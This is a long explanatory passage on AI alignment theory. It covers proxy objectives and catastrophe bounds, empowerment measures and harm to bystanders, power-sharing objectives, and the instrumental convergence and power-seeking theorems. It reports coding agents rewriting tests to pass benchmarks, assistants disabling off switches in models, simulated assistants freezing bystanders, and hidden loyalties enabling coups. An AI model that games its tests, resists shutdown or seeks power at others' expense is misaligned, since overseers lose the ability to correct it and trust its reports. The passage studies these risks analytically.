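Marklund and colleagues define catastrophe using two baselines. The *contemporary value* is the best average result an agent can achieve with no information about the world or about what the designer wants. An untrained humanoid robot, for example, falls over and lies there, which helps nobody and does little damage. The *primordial value* is the best average result from a fully competent agent whose reward has nothing to do with what the designer wants. Such an agent would rearrange the world to suit an arbitrary score, and because nearly all arrangements of the world are worth close to nothing to people, the primordial value is close to zero. Performance is catastrophic if it falls below a safety threshold somewhere between the two. A competent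 agent pursuing an unrelated goal would fall below that threshold on average, and a malicious agent could do worse still.

Their Theorem 1 gives a minimum for the information that a safe proxy must carry about the true reward:

information in bits ≥ (1 / p) × D(T, b)

Here T is the safety threshold, and b is the primordial value plus half its standard deviation. *Attainability*, p, is the chance that a capable agent could bring about a given outcome if it tried, averaged over the environments it might turn out to face; the formula uses the figure for the most attainable outcome. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probabilities are:

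D(T, b) = T log₂(T / b) + (1 − T) log₂((1 − T) / (1 − b))

With a threshold of 0.5, a baseline term b of 0.01 and an attainability of one in a million, the divergence is 0.5 × log₂(50) + 0.5 × log₂(0.505) ≈ 2.82 − 0.49, or about 2.33 bits. Dividing this by the attainability gives about 2.3 million bits.

A simplified case, adapted from Marklund and colleagues, shows where the multiplication comes from. Suppose all outcomes are sorted at random into a million groups, and only the outcomes in one group are possible. One outcome in a hundred is safe. The designer has to write the proxy before anyone knows which group is possible. The agent will find out and choose the group's highest-scoring outcome. For the result to be safe half the time, the proxy must, on average, rank a safe outcome highest in half the groups. Improving the odds in one group from one in a hundred to one in two takes at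 least 2.33 bits. Information about one group doesn't help with any other, so the designer must supply at least that many bits for each of the million groups.

2.3 million bits is about 290 kilobytes, roughly the plain text of a short novel. If the designer supplied it by answering one yes-or-no question a minute, each worth at most one bit, it would take nearly twenty working years. A large company could afford that. With these inputs, then, the theorem shows that a safe objective needs more than a sentence, but not that writing one is impossible.

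Marklund and colleagues expect the real inputs to be far more extreme. They consider a coding agent whose outcomes are complete records of future prompts, data and logs. Specifying one such outcome might take terabytes, and a contingency plan might need millions or billions of them. The bound is very sensitive to attainability. If attainability is one in a trillion, the same sum gives 2.3 trillion bits, or about 290 gigabytes. The bound is much less sensitive to the baseline term, b. Cutting b from 0.01 to 10⁻¹⁰⁰ raises the number of bits needed per group only from 2.33 to about 165. For the formula to give a terabyte per group, b would have to be a decimal point followed by trillions of zeros. A value that small is conceivable when an outcome is a record terabytes long, since almost every random record of that length is gibberish, but nobody has measured b.

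### What the bound takes for granted

The theorem's most doubtful assumption is that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent. Under that assumption, knowing that one outcome is terrible would not help predict the reward of an outcome that differs from it by a single second. But people value similar outcomes similarly. Someone who knows that the owner does not want her suppliers bankrupted on a Monday can infer that she does not want them bankrupted on a Tuesday either.

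Theorem 2 partly fixes this. It groups outcomes into cells and assumes that the true reward is the same for every outcome within a cell and independent between cells. The formula stays the same, except that attainability now means the chance that a capable agent could reach a given cell. A cell is at least as easy to reach as any outcome inside it, so the bound either falls or stays the same. In the illustration, the requirement would drop from 2.3 million bits to about 2,300 if the most attainable cell were within reach one time in a thousand, and to two or three bits if some cell were almost always within reach.

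Marklund and colleagues doubt that grouping outcomes into cells lowers the bound much. They argue that similar outcomes tend to be attainable together, and in the extreme case, where an agent can reach either all of a cell or none of it, grouping doesn't change the bound at all. Their argument is reasonable for narrow cells, such as near-identical server logs, but much less convincing for the broad categories people think in. "Nobody was robbed" covers a huge variety of outcomes, and in almost any environment a capable agent could reach some of them. Theorem 2 also allows no learning from one cell to another, although someone who hates theft usually dislikes fraud too. The size of the real requirement depends almost entirely on richer forms of generalisation, which they leave to future work.

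The theorem also assumes that what people want is unrelated to which outcomes are possible. This is at best approximately true, because people evolved to want the kind of world they live in.

The theorem assumes an agent that knows its environment completely and always takes the action with the highest expected proxy reward. No existing system does this. Developers usually stop training early or keep a model close to an earlier version of itself, then deploy it with fixed parameters. Marklund and colleagues accept that such a system is not explicitly optimising a consequentialist objective once deployed, though it might behave as if it were. They also prove that an agent with suitably limited capability can do better than the contemporary value on an imperfect proxy. The theorem therefore describes a limit that systems might approach as they improve, but it does not show how close today's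 agents are.

The definition of catastrophe has itself needed work. A later paper, *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026), calls a baseline built on an agent with an unrelated goal "problematic", because its validity depends on what such an agent would achieve in a given environment, which is not obvious. The paper instead compares an agent's results with the value people would get if nobody deployed the agent, and with *orthogonal value*, which is what they would get from a very simple course of events unconnected to their preferences.

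The computer game *Minecraft*, in which players build cities out of blocks, illustrates the difference. Suppose a player has spent a long time on a city and then brings in an AI helper. If each block in the world were changed to a random type, the city would be gone, and that is roughly what orthogonal value represents. Under the newer definition, the severity of a catastrophe is how far the helper's results fall from the no-helper value towards that level, so a robot that knocks over a vase has done damage without causing a catastrophe. This matches the ordinary meaning of "catastrophe" better than the March definition did, because it measures how much of what people have built a system undoes. However, the March theorem uses the older baseline, and its numbers don't automatically carry over to the new one.

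### Common sense in language models

These theorems treat an objective as a formula, but the owner's assistant receives an English sentence and interprets it using everything its model has learned about people. The best objection to this line of argument is based on that difference.

Thorstad tried Russell's cancer example on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that he describes as far from the best available. He asked it to suppose it was a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and it listed some sensible strategies. He then asked whether it would consider infecting every living human with tumours to speed up the research. It answered no, because its goal would be to end suffering and save lives without causing needless harm. It also rejected collecting keys and ignoring the chests, noting that the game gives points for opened chests.

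Thorstad draws on the philosophers Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini, who argue that there is no reason to assume an advanced system would need its goals written as code. A goal reduced to code can easily go badly wrong, because code contains only what the programmer puts there. Language models, they argue, show a consistently high degree of moral understanding, which makes them much less likely to exploit an unlucky choice of words. Thorstad thinks something similar about goal misgeneralisation. The agent with the keys was a simple system trained on one game, whereas a model trained on nearly every area of human knowledge is far less likely to mistake collecting keys for the goal of the game.

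Thorstad argues that the degree of misalignment matters. A system that gave slightly too much weight to people drinking green tea would be misaligned, but nobody would need to worry about it. A catastrophe requires a system that gives far too little weight to humanity's disempowerment, or so much weight to some other goal that it outweighs everything else. Thorstad finds no known example that comes close to this.

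Much of this objection is right. Present language models are unlike the assistant that ruins a town because nobody told it not to. Asked to "make me as powerful as possible", one would very probably give advice about networking. To the extent that a model reads instructions as a decent employee would, it fills in most of what they omit. The objection also weakens the information bound. Marklund and colleagues count all the information the proxy carries about what people want, whatever its source, and a library of human writing may carry much more than a short novel.

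But the objection assumes that a model will act on what it understands. GPT-4o's answer shows that it can tell what a decent person would say about tumours, as one would expect, since developers train chat models to give answers that people approve of. When they train a model to carry out long tasks, they often reward it for something else, such as code that passes its tests. A model that has learned to give the right answer in conversation may still pursue a high score when it carries out a task.

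Goodhart's law applies even when everyone understands the aim. The members of Neth's department know what research is for and why publishing the same paper five times is bad for it, but they do it because the department counts papers. The gardener with the bucket on its head might not have understood what tomatoes need, but understanding alone would not have given it a reason to take the bucket off.

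Coding agents provide the clearest evidence that the same thing happens with language models. Unit tests are short programs that check whether a piece of code works, and developers use the results to score models. Marklund and colleagues point to reports of agents that modify the tests to improve their benchmark results, and cite *ImpossibleBench* (2026), by Ziqian Zhong, Aditi Raghunathan and Nicholas Carlini, which measures how readily language models exploit test cases. Any current model can explain that rewriting a failing test does not fix the program, so most of this behaviour is unlikely to come from misunderstanding the request, although a model may sometimes sincerely believe the test is wrong. The assistant that cancelled a stranger's gym reservation fits the same pattern on a smaller scale, since a chatbot asked about this in the abstract would almost certainly call it unfair.

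Thorstad could accept all this and keep his main point. An altered test is easy to spot and fix, and a model that will cheat on a test might still refuse to hurt anyone. The coding evidence shows that models don't always act on what they understand, but it is little help in judging how much they would sacrifice for a score. It also doesn't show whether the gap narrows as models improve or widens as tasks grow longer and harder to check.

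Common sense protects the firm owner best against plans that would horrify anybody, such as giving the whole town tumours. It helps much less against a plan to drop one struggling supplier, squeeze the next on price and buy the third one's warehouse from the receivers, because firms do each of these things every week and the harm comes from their combined effect. Marklund and colleagues observe that a designer can nearly always rule out a bad outcome once somebody has identified it, and that the difficulty is the number of outcomes nobody has thought of. The owner could add a sentence to the goal to protect her suppliers, but it would still leave out her bank, her tenants and the local newspaper.

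## Making a user as powerful as possible

Even a longer instruction that protected the bank, the tenants and the newspaper would leave the word "powerful" undefined. The assistant needs some way to tell whether its owner has more power on Friday than on Monday. It could go by her money, the offices she holds, her influence over other people, or the range of things she could bring about. People often have one of these without another. A retired judge, for example, may have plenty of influence but no office. Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, counts what it means for AI systems to gain power and for people to lose it among the questions that come before any estimate of how likely a takeover is. The question comes up just as early for a single user, because the assistant will maximise whichever measure it chooses.

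### Money, office, influence and options

Money is the easiest of the four to track. An assistant that maximises the owner's net worth will raise prices, cut costs and sell idle assets. It will also resist any use of her money that brings no return, such as a holiday or a loan to her brother, although the freedom to do such things is a large part of why people want to be rich. Net worth is only partly relative, since a good new product can make the owner and the whole town better off. But much of what money buys is other people's time, or something scarce such as land, and for those purchases her share of all the money matters more than the amount she has. If everyone in the county had twice as much money tomorrow, she could hire roughly as many people as she can today.

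Political office is an entirely relative form of power. A council has one chair, so while a user holds that post, nobody else can. An assistant that measured her power by the offices she held would campaign hard for her but be indifferent to whether she governed well. Anything that made the post harder to lose would serve its goal, including quietly discouraging other candidates.

A user's influence might mean the number of people who do as she asks. That number is the same whether people trust her judgement or obey because the assistant has bought up their mortgages, and buying mortgages may be quicker than earning trust. When people comply because they have to, her gain is directly their loss, since she now makes a choice that used to be theirs. Persuasion need not involve such a loss, for example when a town takes her advice about flood defences.

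Of the possible meanings of power, the range of outcomes a user could bring about is the least obviously relative to what other people have. If the assistant teaches her Spanish, she gains options without anyone else losing any. One person's options reduce another's only when both depend on something scarce. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a scheduling assistant that keeps reserving the few good meeting rooms for its manager, which makes it harder for her colleagues to organise their own work. The assistant can do this without tracking its effect on them. This meaning of power leaves out whether any of the outcomes is worth having. It is also the one that researchers have defined mathematically.

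### Empowerment as information

Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv proposed empowerment in 2005. They treated a person's actions as messages that go into a noisy telephone line, and the later state of the world as what comes out at the other end. Empowerment is the capacity of that line. As Ji, Levine and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Empowerment*, give the original definition, the empowerment of a person in state s is

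E(s) = max I(A; S′ | s)

Here A is a sequence of actions of fixed length and S′ is the state of the world when the sequence ends. I is mutual information, the number of bits of uncertainty about S′ that an observer would lose by learning A. The maximum is over all the ways the person might choose her actions.

In a world without chance, the owner's empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of states she can reach. Chance lowers it. Suppose she can tell the council to approve or reject a plan. If the council always obeys, she has 1 bit. If it does the opposite one time in ten, she has about 0.53 bits. If it ignores her and tosses a coin, she has none, even though both results are still possible. Outcomes that result from luck or someone else's kindness don't add to her empowerment.

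The maximum in the formula makes this a measure of what a person could do. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) explain in *Empowerment* that an agent seeking empowerment only calculates how it could affect the world, and need not use any of that potential. Ji and colleagues call this measure *potential* empowerment and contrast it with *effective* empowerment, which drops the maximum and measures how much a person's actual way of acting shapes what follows. In their example, a hill is easier to descend than to climb. An agent that maximises potential empowerment goes to the top, where every path is open, and stays there, while one that maximises effective empowerment sets off down the various paths.

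An assistant that maximised its owner's potential empowerment would keep as many options open to her as possible, even though building anything requires giving some up. It would prefer cash to a factory and a short lease to a long one, and it would count most promises as losses because they limit what she can do later.

This approach appeals to designers because the assistant need not guess what its user wants. A theorem by Ji and colleagues supports it. They prove that in a world with a finite number of states, an agent's empowerment sets a minimum for how well it can adapt to a goal it learns only later. The proof assumes that the possible goals are spread evenly in all directions. If they are lopsided, a highly empowered position can be useless. Human goals are surely lopsided, since people care a great deal about a few features of the world and not at all about most others.

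Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, construct environments in which maximising a user's empowerment goes badly wrong. Suppose the firm's assistant can give its owner either of two control panels. One lets her bring about any of eight results that she might want, which is 3 bits of empowerment. The other has twenty switches that turn twenty lamps on and off in an empty warehouse. The lamps can form more than a million patterns, so that panel gives her 20 bits, and an assistant that maximises her empowerment will choose it. In simulated random environments, the researchers also compared empowerment with two measures that take goals into account. The three scores were correlated, but they agreed on the best state only about half the time. The researchers do not claim that any of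 the three measures is a safe objective by itself.

Empowerment also assumes that a person never chooses the wrong option by mistake. Heitzig and Potham (2026) write in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* that an assistant that maximised empowerment would offer as many options as it could. They prefer a measure that allows for mistakes. With their suggested settings, this measure is highest at 19 options for someone who is twenty times as likely to pick the option she wants as any particular wrong one.

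A language model told to make its owner powerful would probably not calculate any of this. The measure is still useful because it puts what the owner gains and what other people lose in the same unit.

### What the bystander loses

Suppose the owner can bring about any of four outcomes. So can a haulier in the same town, who could keep driving for her, drive for a competitor, sell his business or buy a second lorry. The assistant then buys the only lorry yard in the district and the loan on the haulier's lorry. The owner can now bring about any of eight outcomes. The haulier has only one left, because he will end up driving for her on her terms whatever he does.

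Her empowerment has risen from 2 bits to 3, and his has fallen from 2 bits to 0. A score that counts only the user has risen by 1 bit, while their total has fallen from 4 bits to 3.

The joint score falls after the purchase because it adds bits. If it added the numbers of outcomes instead, it would rise from eight to nine, and the purchase would look like a small improvement. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the numbers of outcomes, so the joint score tracks how many combinations the two people could produce between them, which drops from sixteen to eight. Counting combinations is sensible, but it protects the haulier only up to a point. If the purchase had given the owner 32 outcomes, or 5 bits, the joint score would have risen even though the haulier would still have had no choice left.

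Yang and colleagues studied assistants that serve one user in the presence of a bystander. They define *bystander disempowerment* as the bystander's total effective empowerment over a whole run with a reference assistant, minus the same total with the trained assistant. Both totals give later steps slightly less weight. If the result is positive, the trained assistant has disempowered the bystander.

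Their theorem concerns actions that raise the user's empowerment and lower the bystander's. If the trained assistant takes such actions more often than the reference assistant does, and the extra harm exceeds what the bystander gains from the rest of its behaviour, he ends up with less control. For example, if ten extra actions each reduce his empowerment by half a bit, he is worse off unless he gains at least 5 bits from the rest of the assistant's behaviour. The result is close to simple arithmetic, because the theorem assumes a limit on the offsetting gains and does not derive one. But its conditions don't require the assistant to bear the bystander ill will, or even to know that he exists.

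To find out how often this happens, Yang and colleagues built a set of small simulated worlds called Disempower-Grid. Each is a five-by-five board with walls and movable boxes. The user and the bystander walk towards goal squares, and when one of them reaches a goal, a new one appears elsewhere. The assistant helps by moving boxes. The researchers generated 400 layouts, 100 for each of four sets of abilities, and trained assistants either to maximise the user's empowerment or to infer where the user was going and help with that. The reference assistant acted at random. The table shows the share of layouts in which the trained assistant disempowered the bystander.

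| What the assistant can do | Empowerment maximisation | Goal inference |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box on the board | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

Giving the assistant more abilities did not always increase harm. Letting it pull boxes as well as push them made no statistically significant difference. Letting it move any box cut the rate under empowerment maximisation from 56% to 31%, perhaps because it then had more ways to help the user and fewer of them got in the bystander's way.

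The power to freeze the bystander had very different effects under the two objectives. Under goal inference the rate reached 96%, and in one layout that Yang and colleagues examined closely, the assistant froze the bystander whenever he tried to move near the user. They suggest that his movements acted as noise that interfered with the user's progress, and that freezing him removed it. The empowerment score already assumed that the bystander would move at random, so an assistant trained on it had little to gain from stopping him. These explanations are hypotheses, but the gap between 27% under empowerment and 96% under goal inference, on the same kind of board, is strong evidence that the objective matters. It is also evidence against the idea that an assistant becomes harmless once it knows what its user wants, since the goal-inference assistants were aiming at the user's actual destination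 and did more damage.

Yang and colleagues use the word "capability" for something closer to access. The four rows differ in what the assistant can do to the board, but the training method stays the same. The experiment therefore gives no direct evidence about what happens when an assistant gets better at planning.

Some of the measured harm depends on what the assistant is compared with. In one layout, the bystander starts in a corner behind a box, and the assistant leaves the box there because the user never needs that corner. This counts as disempowerment because an assistant that moved boxes at random would eventually have let him out. He may have lost nothing compared with having no assistant. The harm is clearer in other cases. In one, the assistant pushed boxes towards the bystander's goal, could not pull them back, and then stood on the goal square for the rest of the run.

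Yang and colleagues also tried to fix this with an assistant that maximises the sum of both people's empowerment. They tested it in a further 110 layouts, where each person had to collect a key before entering a goal. An assistant that maximised only the user's empowerment disempowered the bystander in 106 of them. In 52% of those 106, the joint objective increased the bystander's empowerment, and in the other 48% it had no significant effect. The bystander reached more goals, but the user reached significantly fewer, so a user would have a reason to choose the assistant that ignores bystanders. The sum also weighted the two people equally, and there is no agreed way to set the weights. With many bystanders, the assistant would have to know what each of them can do.

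These percentages don't estimate how often a real assistant would harm a real bystander. The boards are tiny and crowded, and the program that generates them begins by boxing the user in, so that the assistant has something to do. The measure covers only the next three steps. The estimation procedure varies one person's first move and then moves everybody at random, so it misses any influence that requires a plan. The simulated people follow fixed routes, whereas a real haulier could complain, hire a lawyer or organise the other hauliers. A real assistant could also run for years in thousands of copies. The boards do show that ordinary training on a user's interests can lead an assistant with no hostile aim to take control away from a bystander, and that this happens in many layouts that nobody designed by hand to produce that result.

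### An objective that shares power

If the assistant maximises a plain sum of people's power, a large enough gain for the owner can outweigh the loss of the haulier's last choice. In August 2026, Heitzig and Potham proposed an objective meant to prevent this, which starts from a different measure of each person's power. For every goal that the person might have, the assistant estimates the chance that she would attain it if she tried, with a discount for delay. It raises each chance to an exponent greater than one, so that reliable options count for more, then adds the results and takes the base-2 logarithm. Someone who can secure any of k different goals for certain has log₂ k bits of power, the same figure that empowerment gives. With their suggested exponent of 2, someone who can only choose between two coin tosses, with four different results between them, has zero bits.

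The second step combines the individual figures, I, into one figure for everybody:

P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI)

The sum runs over all the people whom the assistant's actions might affect, and ξ (the Greek letter xi) sets the aversion to inequality. When ξ is 1, a person with no bits adds 1 to the sum, a person with one bit adds a half and a person with three bits adds an eighth. The minus sign makes a large sum a low score, so the people with the least power affect the score most. Heitzig and Potham derive this form from a list of axioms. Under one axiom, moving power from a stronger person to a weaker one, without reversing their order, must raise the score. Under another, adding an all-powerful person must leave the score unchanged.

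The axioms allow any positive ξ. Suppose that the outcomes in the haulier example are separate goals that each person can certainly attain, and ignore the discount for delay. If ξ is 1, the sum before the purchase is ¼ + ¼ = ½, so P is 1 bit. After the purchase, the sum is ⅛ + 1, so P is about −0.17 bits. P therefore falls by 1.17 bits, slightly more than the plain sum did.

P falls for every permitted value of ξ, but the degree of protection varies. If ξ is at least ½, no gain to the owner can make up for the haulier's loss. If ξ is 0.1, the assistant could justify the purchase by giving the owner a little over 20 outcomes, which is not much safer than the plain sum, where the break-even point is 16. Heitzig and Potham set ξ to 1 in the forerunner of this work, *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025). At that value, no gain to one other person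 who also started with a single bit can justify taking someone's last bit, but gains to two such people could. If ξ is 2, even gains to three such people can't justify it.

An assistant that maximised P would hardly serve its owner, even though she was paying for it. It would spend its time on people with almost no power, because changes in their power affect P most. Heitzig and Potham mention a version that fits her case better, in which the assistant serves its user as usual but within a constraint, for instance that the long-run power of everybody taken together must not fall. Under that rule it could teach her Spanish but could not buy the lorry yard on the terms above. The constraint is more specific than a general penalty on side effects, because it concerns only what other people are able to do, not the rest of the environment.

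Power sharing remains untested. The 2026 paper contains proofs and small worked models but no experiments. The 2025 paper reports one experiment, in which a simulated robot had to help a person past a locked door without knowing where the person wanted to go. In all five training runs, the robot fetched the key, opened the door and moved out of the way. This is encouraging evidence of helpfulness, but the simulation included only one person, so it could not test how power would be shared between people.

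A real assistant would also need a list of possible human goals and a model of how people behave, and the scores depend on both. If the list distinguished fifty kinds of yacht but had only one entry for "stays out of debt", the scores would exaggerate the power of people who buy yachts. Heitzig and Potham raise the general problem and the question of who counts as a person in very large settings, and they ask for independent attempts to break the whole approach.

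### The user who wants domination

The owner in the running example would be appalled to learn what happened to the haulier. Another owner might give the same instruction and be delighted with the result, and that would be misuse. Even if an assistant agrees completely with a user who wants to dominate her neighbours, it is misaligned with the neighbours.

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar considered this problem at the scale of a state in *AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 report from the research organisation Forethought. People who seized power in the past needed soldiers and officials to carry out their orders, and sometimes enough of them refused. AI systems that can do the same work would weaken that check. The report focuses on AI systems that the head of an institution makes loyal to himself alone, loyalties secretly built into a system, and small groups with exclusive access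 to the most useful capabilities. Its remedies include rules that forbid AI systems to help with a coup and audits for hidden loyalties.

In such a case, making the system better at following the user's intentions offers no protection and may make things worse. A system that understands a would-be dictator perfectly will carry out his plan, including the parts he was too cautious to write down, where a misunderstanding might have ruined it. Limits that protect other people don't have this weakness. A rule that the assistant must not take away a bystander's last real choice blocks the lorry-yard purchase whether or not the owner would have approved of it, so the assistant doesn't have to work out what the owner would want.

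A rule against reducing other people's power can forbid too much. If the owner makes a better product, her competitors lose customers and some of their options, and every election leaves the losers with less power than they hoped for. Most societies accept these losses but prohibit theft and blackmail, which may take away no more of the victim's empowerment, measured in bits. A measure of empowerment can show how much control a person has lost, but not whether the loss was fair. An assistant that used it would also need law or custom, which brings back some of the detail about human values that the measure was supposed to make unnecessary.

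The essay *human empowerment in an ai society* argues that asking why people who grab power would succeed is more useful than dwelling on their greed. On that view, the owner's delight matters less than the fact that one person with a good assistant could buy the only yard in the district and the loan on the lorry before anyone objected. This is a fair point about towns and states, where other people can set up checks beforehand, but it is less helpful to a developer who has to decide what the assistant should do with the instruction it has just received.

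### Whether the user controls the power

Suppose everything goes well by the owner's own standards. After three years she is worth $50 million and chairs two boards. The assistant manages the investments, drafts the board papers, writes her letters and holds the passwords. She may no longer be able to say what she owns. Judged by her net worth and offices, her power has increased greatly, and the increase is legally hers, but her ability to use it depends on the assistant.

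Empowerment is a better measure than net worth here, provided that the calculation includes how the assistant behaves. If the assistant runs the investments the same way whatever the owner tells it, her instructions carry no information about what happens to the money, and she has 0 bits of control over $50 million. But empowerment doesn't show whether her instructions have the effects she wants. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that information about a person's goals can pass into the world undiminished while she attains none of them, as if someone had swapped all the buttons in a lift. An owner who tells her assistant to be generous to the suppliers and gets foreclosures instead has still affected the world. Detecting this failure requires checking whether people achieve their goals. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues suggest using the logs of a working system to compare how often people reach their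 goals with how often they would by chance.

Even an assistant that aims to increase human power may gain a lot of power itself. Heitzig and Potham give the example of a system that does research and reports all its findings to the user, including some that only the system can understand. Both gain power, but the system gains more. They call this inadvertent power-seeking, and they think it is debatable whether it is a problem as long as the user's power is also growing. It seems to be a problem for the user, because she has her added options only while the assistant keeps cooperating, and she becomes less able to tell whether it is.

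In their analysis of off switches, the assistant can enable or disable two buttons, one that pauses it and one that destroys it. The person has more power while the assistant is running. For most settings, an assistant that maximises her long-term power will disable the destroy button, because pressing it would leave her permanently weaker. It will usually leave the pause button working, but will disable that too if it expects her to press it often enough, or if its help makes a large enough difference to her. So in this model, the goal of empowering her gives a more useful assistant a stronger reason to stop her from switching it off.

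Heitzig and Potham propose that the designer correct this by making the assistant plan as though, at every step, there were a small chance that it would break down or begin working against people. It would then have a reason to avoid making anyone too dependent on it. They have not tested this either. The firm owner could take simpler precautions, such as keeping the passwords herself and continuing to read the contracts, but each would leave her doing some of the work she bought the assistant to do.

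## How a large goal leads to seeking resources and control

An AI assistant that has to ask its owner before every payment could carry out most of its plans for her faster if it held her passwords. It would also get more done with extra computers, a bigger budget and some assurance that nobody will switch it off next month. The same things would help an assistant with a completely different goal, such as curing a disease or winning chess tournaments. This overlap is much of the case for worrying about capable AI.

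### Instrumental convergence

The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would have "drives", by which he meant "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". They would try to improve themselves, preserve their goals, protect themselves from damage and acquire resources. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a lecture on the paper, Omohundro gave the example of a chess robot, which he compared to a human sociopath obsessed with chess. An unplugged robot wins no games, so a robot that plans to win games has a reason to stop people from unplugging it. It also has a reason to break into other machines and copy itself onto them.

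Bostrom gave the idea its usual name. His *instrumental convergence thesis* holds that some instrumental goals would raise the chance of success for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, and that many intelligent agents are therefore likely to pursue them. He describes five:

- *Self-preservation*: an assistant that is still running next year can do more for its owner then.
- *Goal-content integrity*, or keeping its present final goals: if somebody changed the assistant's goal to tidying inboxes, it would stop working on her power.
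- *Cognitive enhancement*: better reasoning and information lead to better plans.
- *Technological perfection*: more efficient methods get more out of the same money and materials.
- *Resource acquisition*: money, computers, land and energy are useful in almost any project.

Bostrom attaches conditions to all of these. Software that can copy itself has little reason to protect any particular copy, so the assistant might let its owner delete nine hundred of its thousand copies if the rest kept running. An agent might change its own goals, for instance by adopting promise-keeping as a final goal so that others would trust it. An agent with good advisers may have little need to become more intelligent itself. And an agent may not find it worthwhile to acquire more resources if it can't easily turn them into something useful, or if it has rivals as strong as itself. Bostrom's most dramatic conclusion,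 that an agent would spread through space gathering matter without limit, applies to a superintelligence with no rivals and very advanced technology, advantages that the firm owner's assistant lacks.

An agent with a modest goal can still have a reason to acquire more resources. Bostrom imagines an agent whose goal is to make exactly 32 paperclips, and which maximises the probability of having done so. After making them, it can count them again, then build better equipment to check the count. Each check adds less certainty than the one before, but the agent keeps going if its goal gives it no reason to do something else or to limit its effort. Similarly, an assistant that has booked a table for four could ring the restaurant every hour to confirm the booking. In practice, a small penalty for effort or for annoying the restaurant would stop it.

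### From useful to catastrophic

Thorstad separates two claims that Bostrom's statement combines, and adds a third, much stronger claim that the argument for existential catastrophe needs. *Goal realisation* is the claim that some things, such as power, would help achieve a wide range of goals. *Goal pursuit* is the claim that a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things. *Catastrophic goal pursuit* is the claim that such agents would be likely to pursue them so far that success would permanently disempower humanity.

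It is hard to dispute that resources and power would help agents achieve many different goals (goal realisation), but it does not follow that agents will seek them (goal pursuit). Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, and he wants to keep being paid, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law. Many people seek some money, far fewer would badly hurt others to get it, and hardly anyone seeks control over all of humanity, which most people would find unappealing even if they expected to succeed. The usefulness of power is therefore weak evidence of how much of it an agent will seek, or what it will give up to get it.

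The argument that an AI could cause a catastrophe short of permanent disempowerment needs only a weaker claim than catastrophic goal pursuit. It must still assume that the agent would pursue resources far enough to do great damage, and would give that damage too little weight.

### The power-seeking theorem

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) shows mathematically that an agent without human instincts can still have reason to seek power. Some researchers suspect that the fear of power-seeking machines only projects those instincts onto them. The paper uses a *Markov decision process*, a simple model of an agent in a world with a fixed set of states. At each step the agent takes an action, moves to another state and collects a reward. A *reward function* represents the goal by giving each state a number. An *optimal policy* is a rule for choosing actions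 that collects as much reward as possible. The *discount rate* γ (gamma) sets how much later rewards count. When γ is near 0, only the next step matters, and when it is near 1, the distant future matters almost as much as the present.

Turner and colleagues treat power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. To measure it in a state s, they ask how well an agent starting there could do on average if its goal came from a range of possible reward functions:

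POWER(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × average of [V\*(s) − R(s)]

V\*(s) is the most reward the agent could collect from s onwards, with later rewards discounted. The definition subtracts R(s), the reward for s itself, because the agent is already there and cannot affect it. The fraction in front stops the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. Empowerment counts the outcomes an agent could bring about, whereas POWER measures how good the best of them would be for an average goal.

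In the simplest case, an agent can either shut down or stay on and then move to one of three other end states, A, B and C. All four end states are permanent, and the agent is patient enough that only the end state matters. Suppose we draw a reward for each end state independently from the same continuous distribution. Each is equally likely to have the highest reward, so avoiding shutdown is best three times in four. If the rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the agent's POWER is ½ once it has shut down and ¾ while A, B and C are all still open. With 99 other end states instead of three, avoiding shutdown would be best 99 times in 100. When the agent avoids shutdown, it does so because another outcome has a higher reward, not because it fears death.

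The theorem relies on a symmetry, so it doesn't require rewards to be drawn at random. Any four different rewards, such as 10, 6, 2 and 0, can be assigned to the four end states in 24 ways. Six of those put the 10 on shutdown, and the other eighteen put it somewhere else. Swapping the rewards of shutdown and A turns any assignment that makes shutdown best into one that makes staying on best, so staying on is best in at least as many assignments as shutdown.

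Turner and colleagues extend this to much larger worlds. Roughly, if the options after one action include a relabelled copy of the options after another, the first action is optimal for at least as many rearrangements of any reward function as the second. In their example from the computer game *Pac-Man*, a player who turns left runs into a ghost and dies at once, while a player who goes elsewhere can reach thousands of other lasting situations. Most possible reward functions for the game therefore favour staying alive, although hardly any of them resemble its real score.

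The result about shutdown applies to agents that maximise their average reward over the long run. If the agent in the simple case looked only one step ahead, it would compare the reward for shutting down with the reward for its first moment of staying on. If those rewards were drawn independently from the same distribution, the agent would be as likely to shut down as to stay on. The tendency to stay on comes from the long horizon, which is one of the features that make a goal large.

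Gaining more power is not always optimal. Turner and colleagues construct a world in which one position has a POWER (their measure of power) of ¾ and another has ⅔, but moving to the stronger position is optimal for only one in three goals. For the rest it is a detour, just as buying a restaurant is a detour for someone who wants dinner. They also point out that the measure can exaggerate what a limited agent can do. For example, it would treat a person as able to win the lottery because she could choose the winning ticket, even though she doesn't know which one it is. They suggest a version that counts only policies the agent knows about, so that learning also increases its power.

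Turner and colleagues say that the theorem does not prove that superintelligent agents will seek power. Real agents often cannot see the full state of the world, and training seldom makes them optimal. The paper also leaves open when seeking power would take power away from others, so the claim that agents would accumulate resources at others' expense is a conjecture extrapolated from the theorem.

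### Thorstad's case against the theorem

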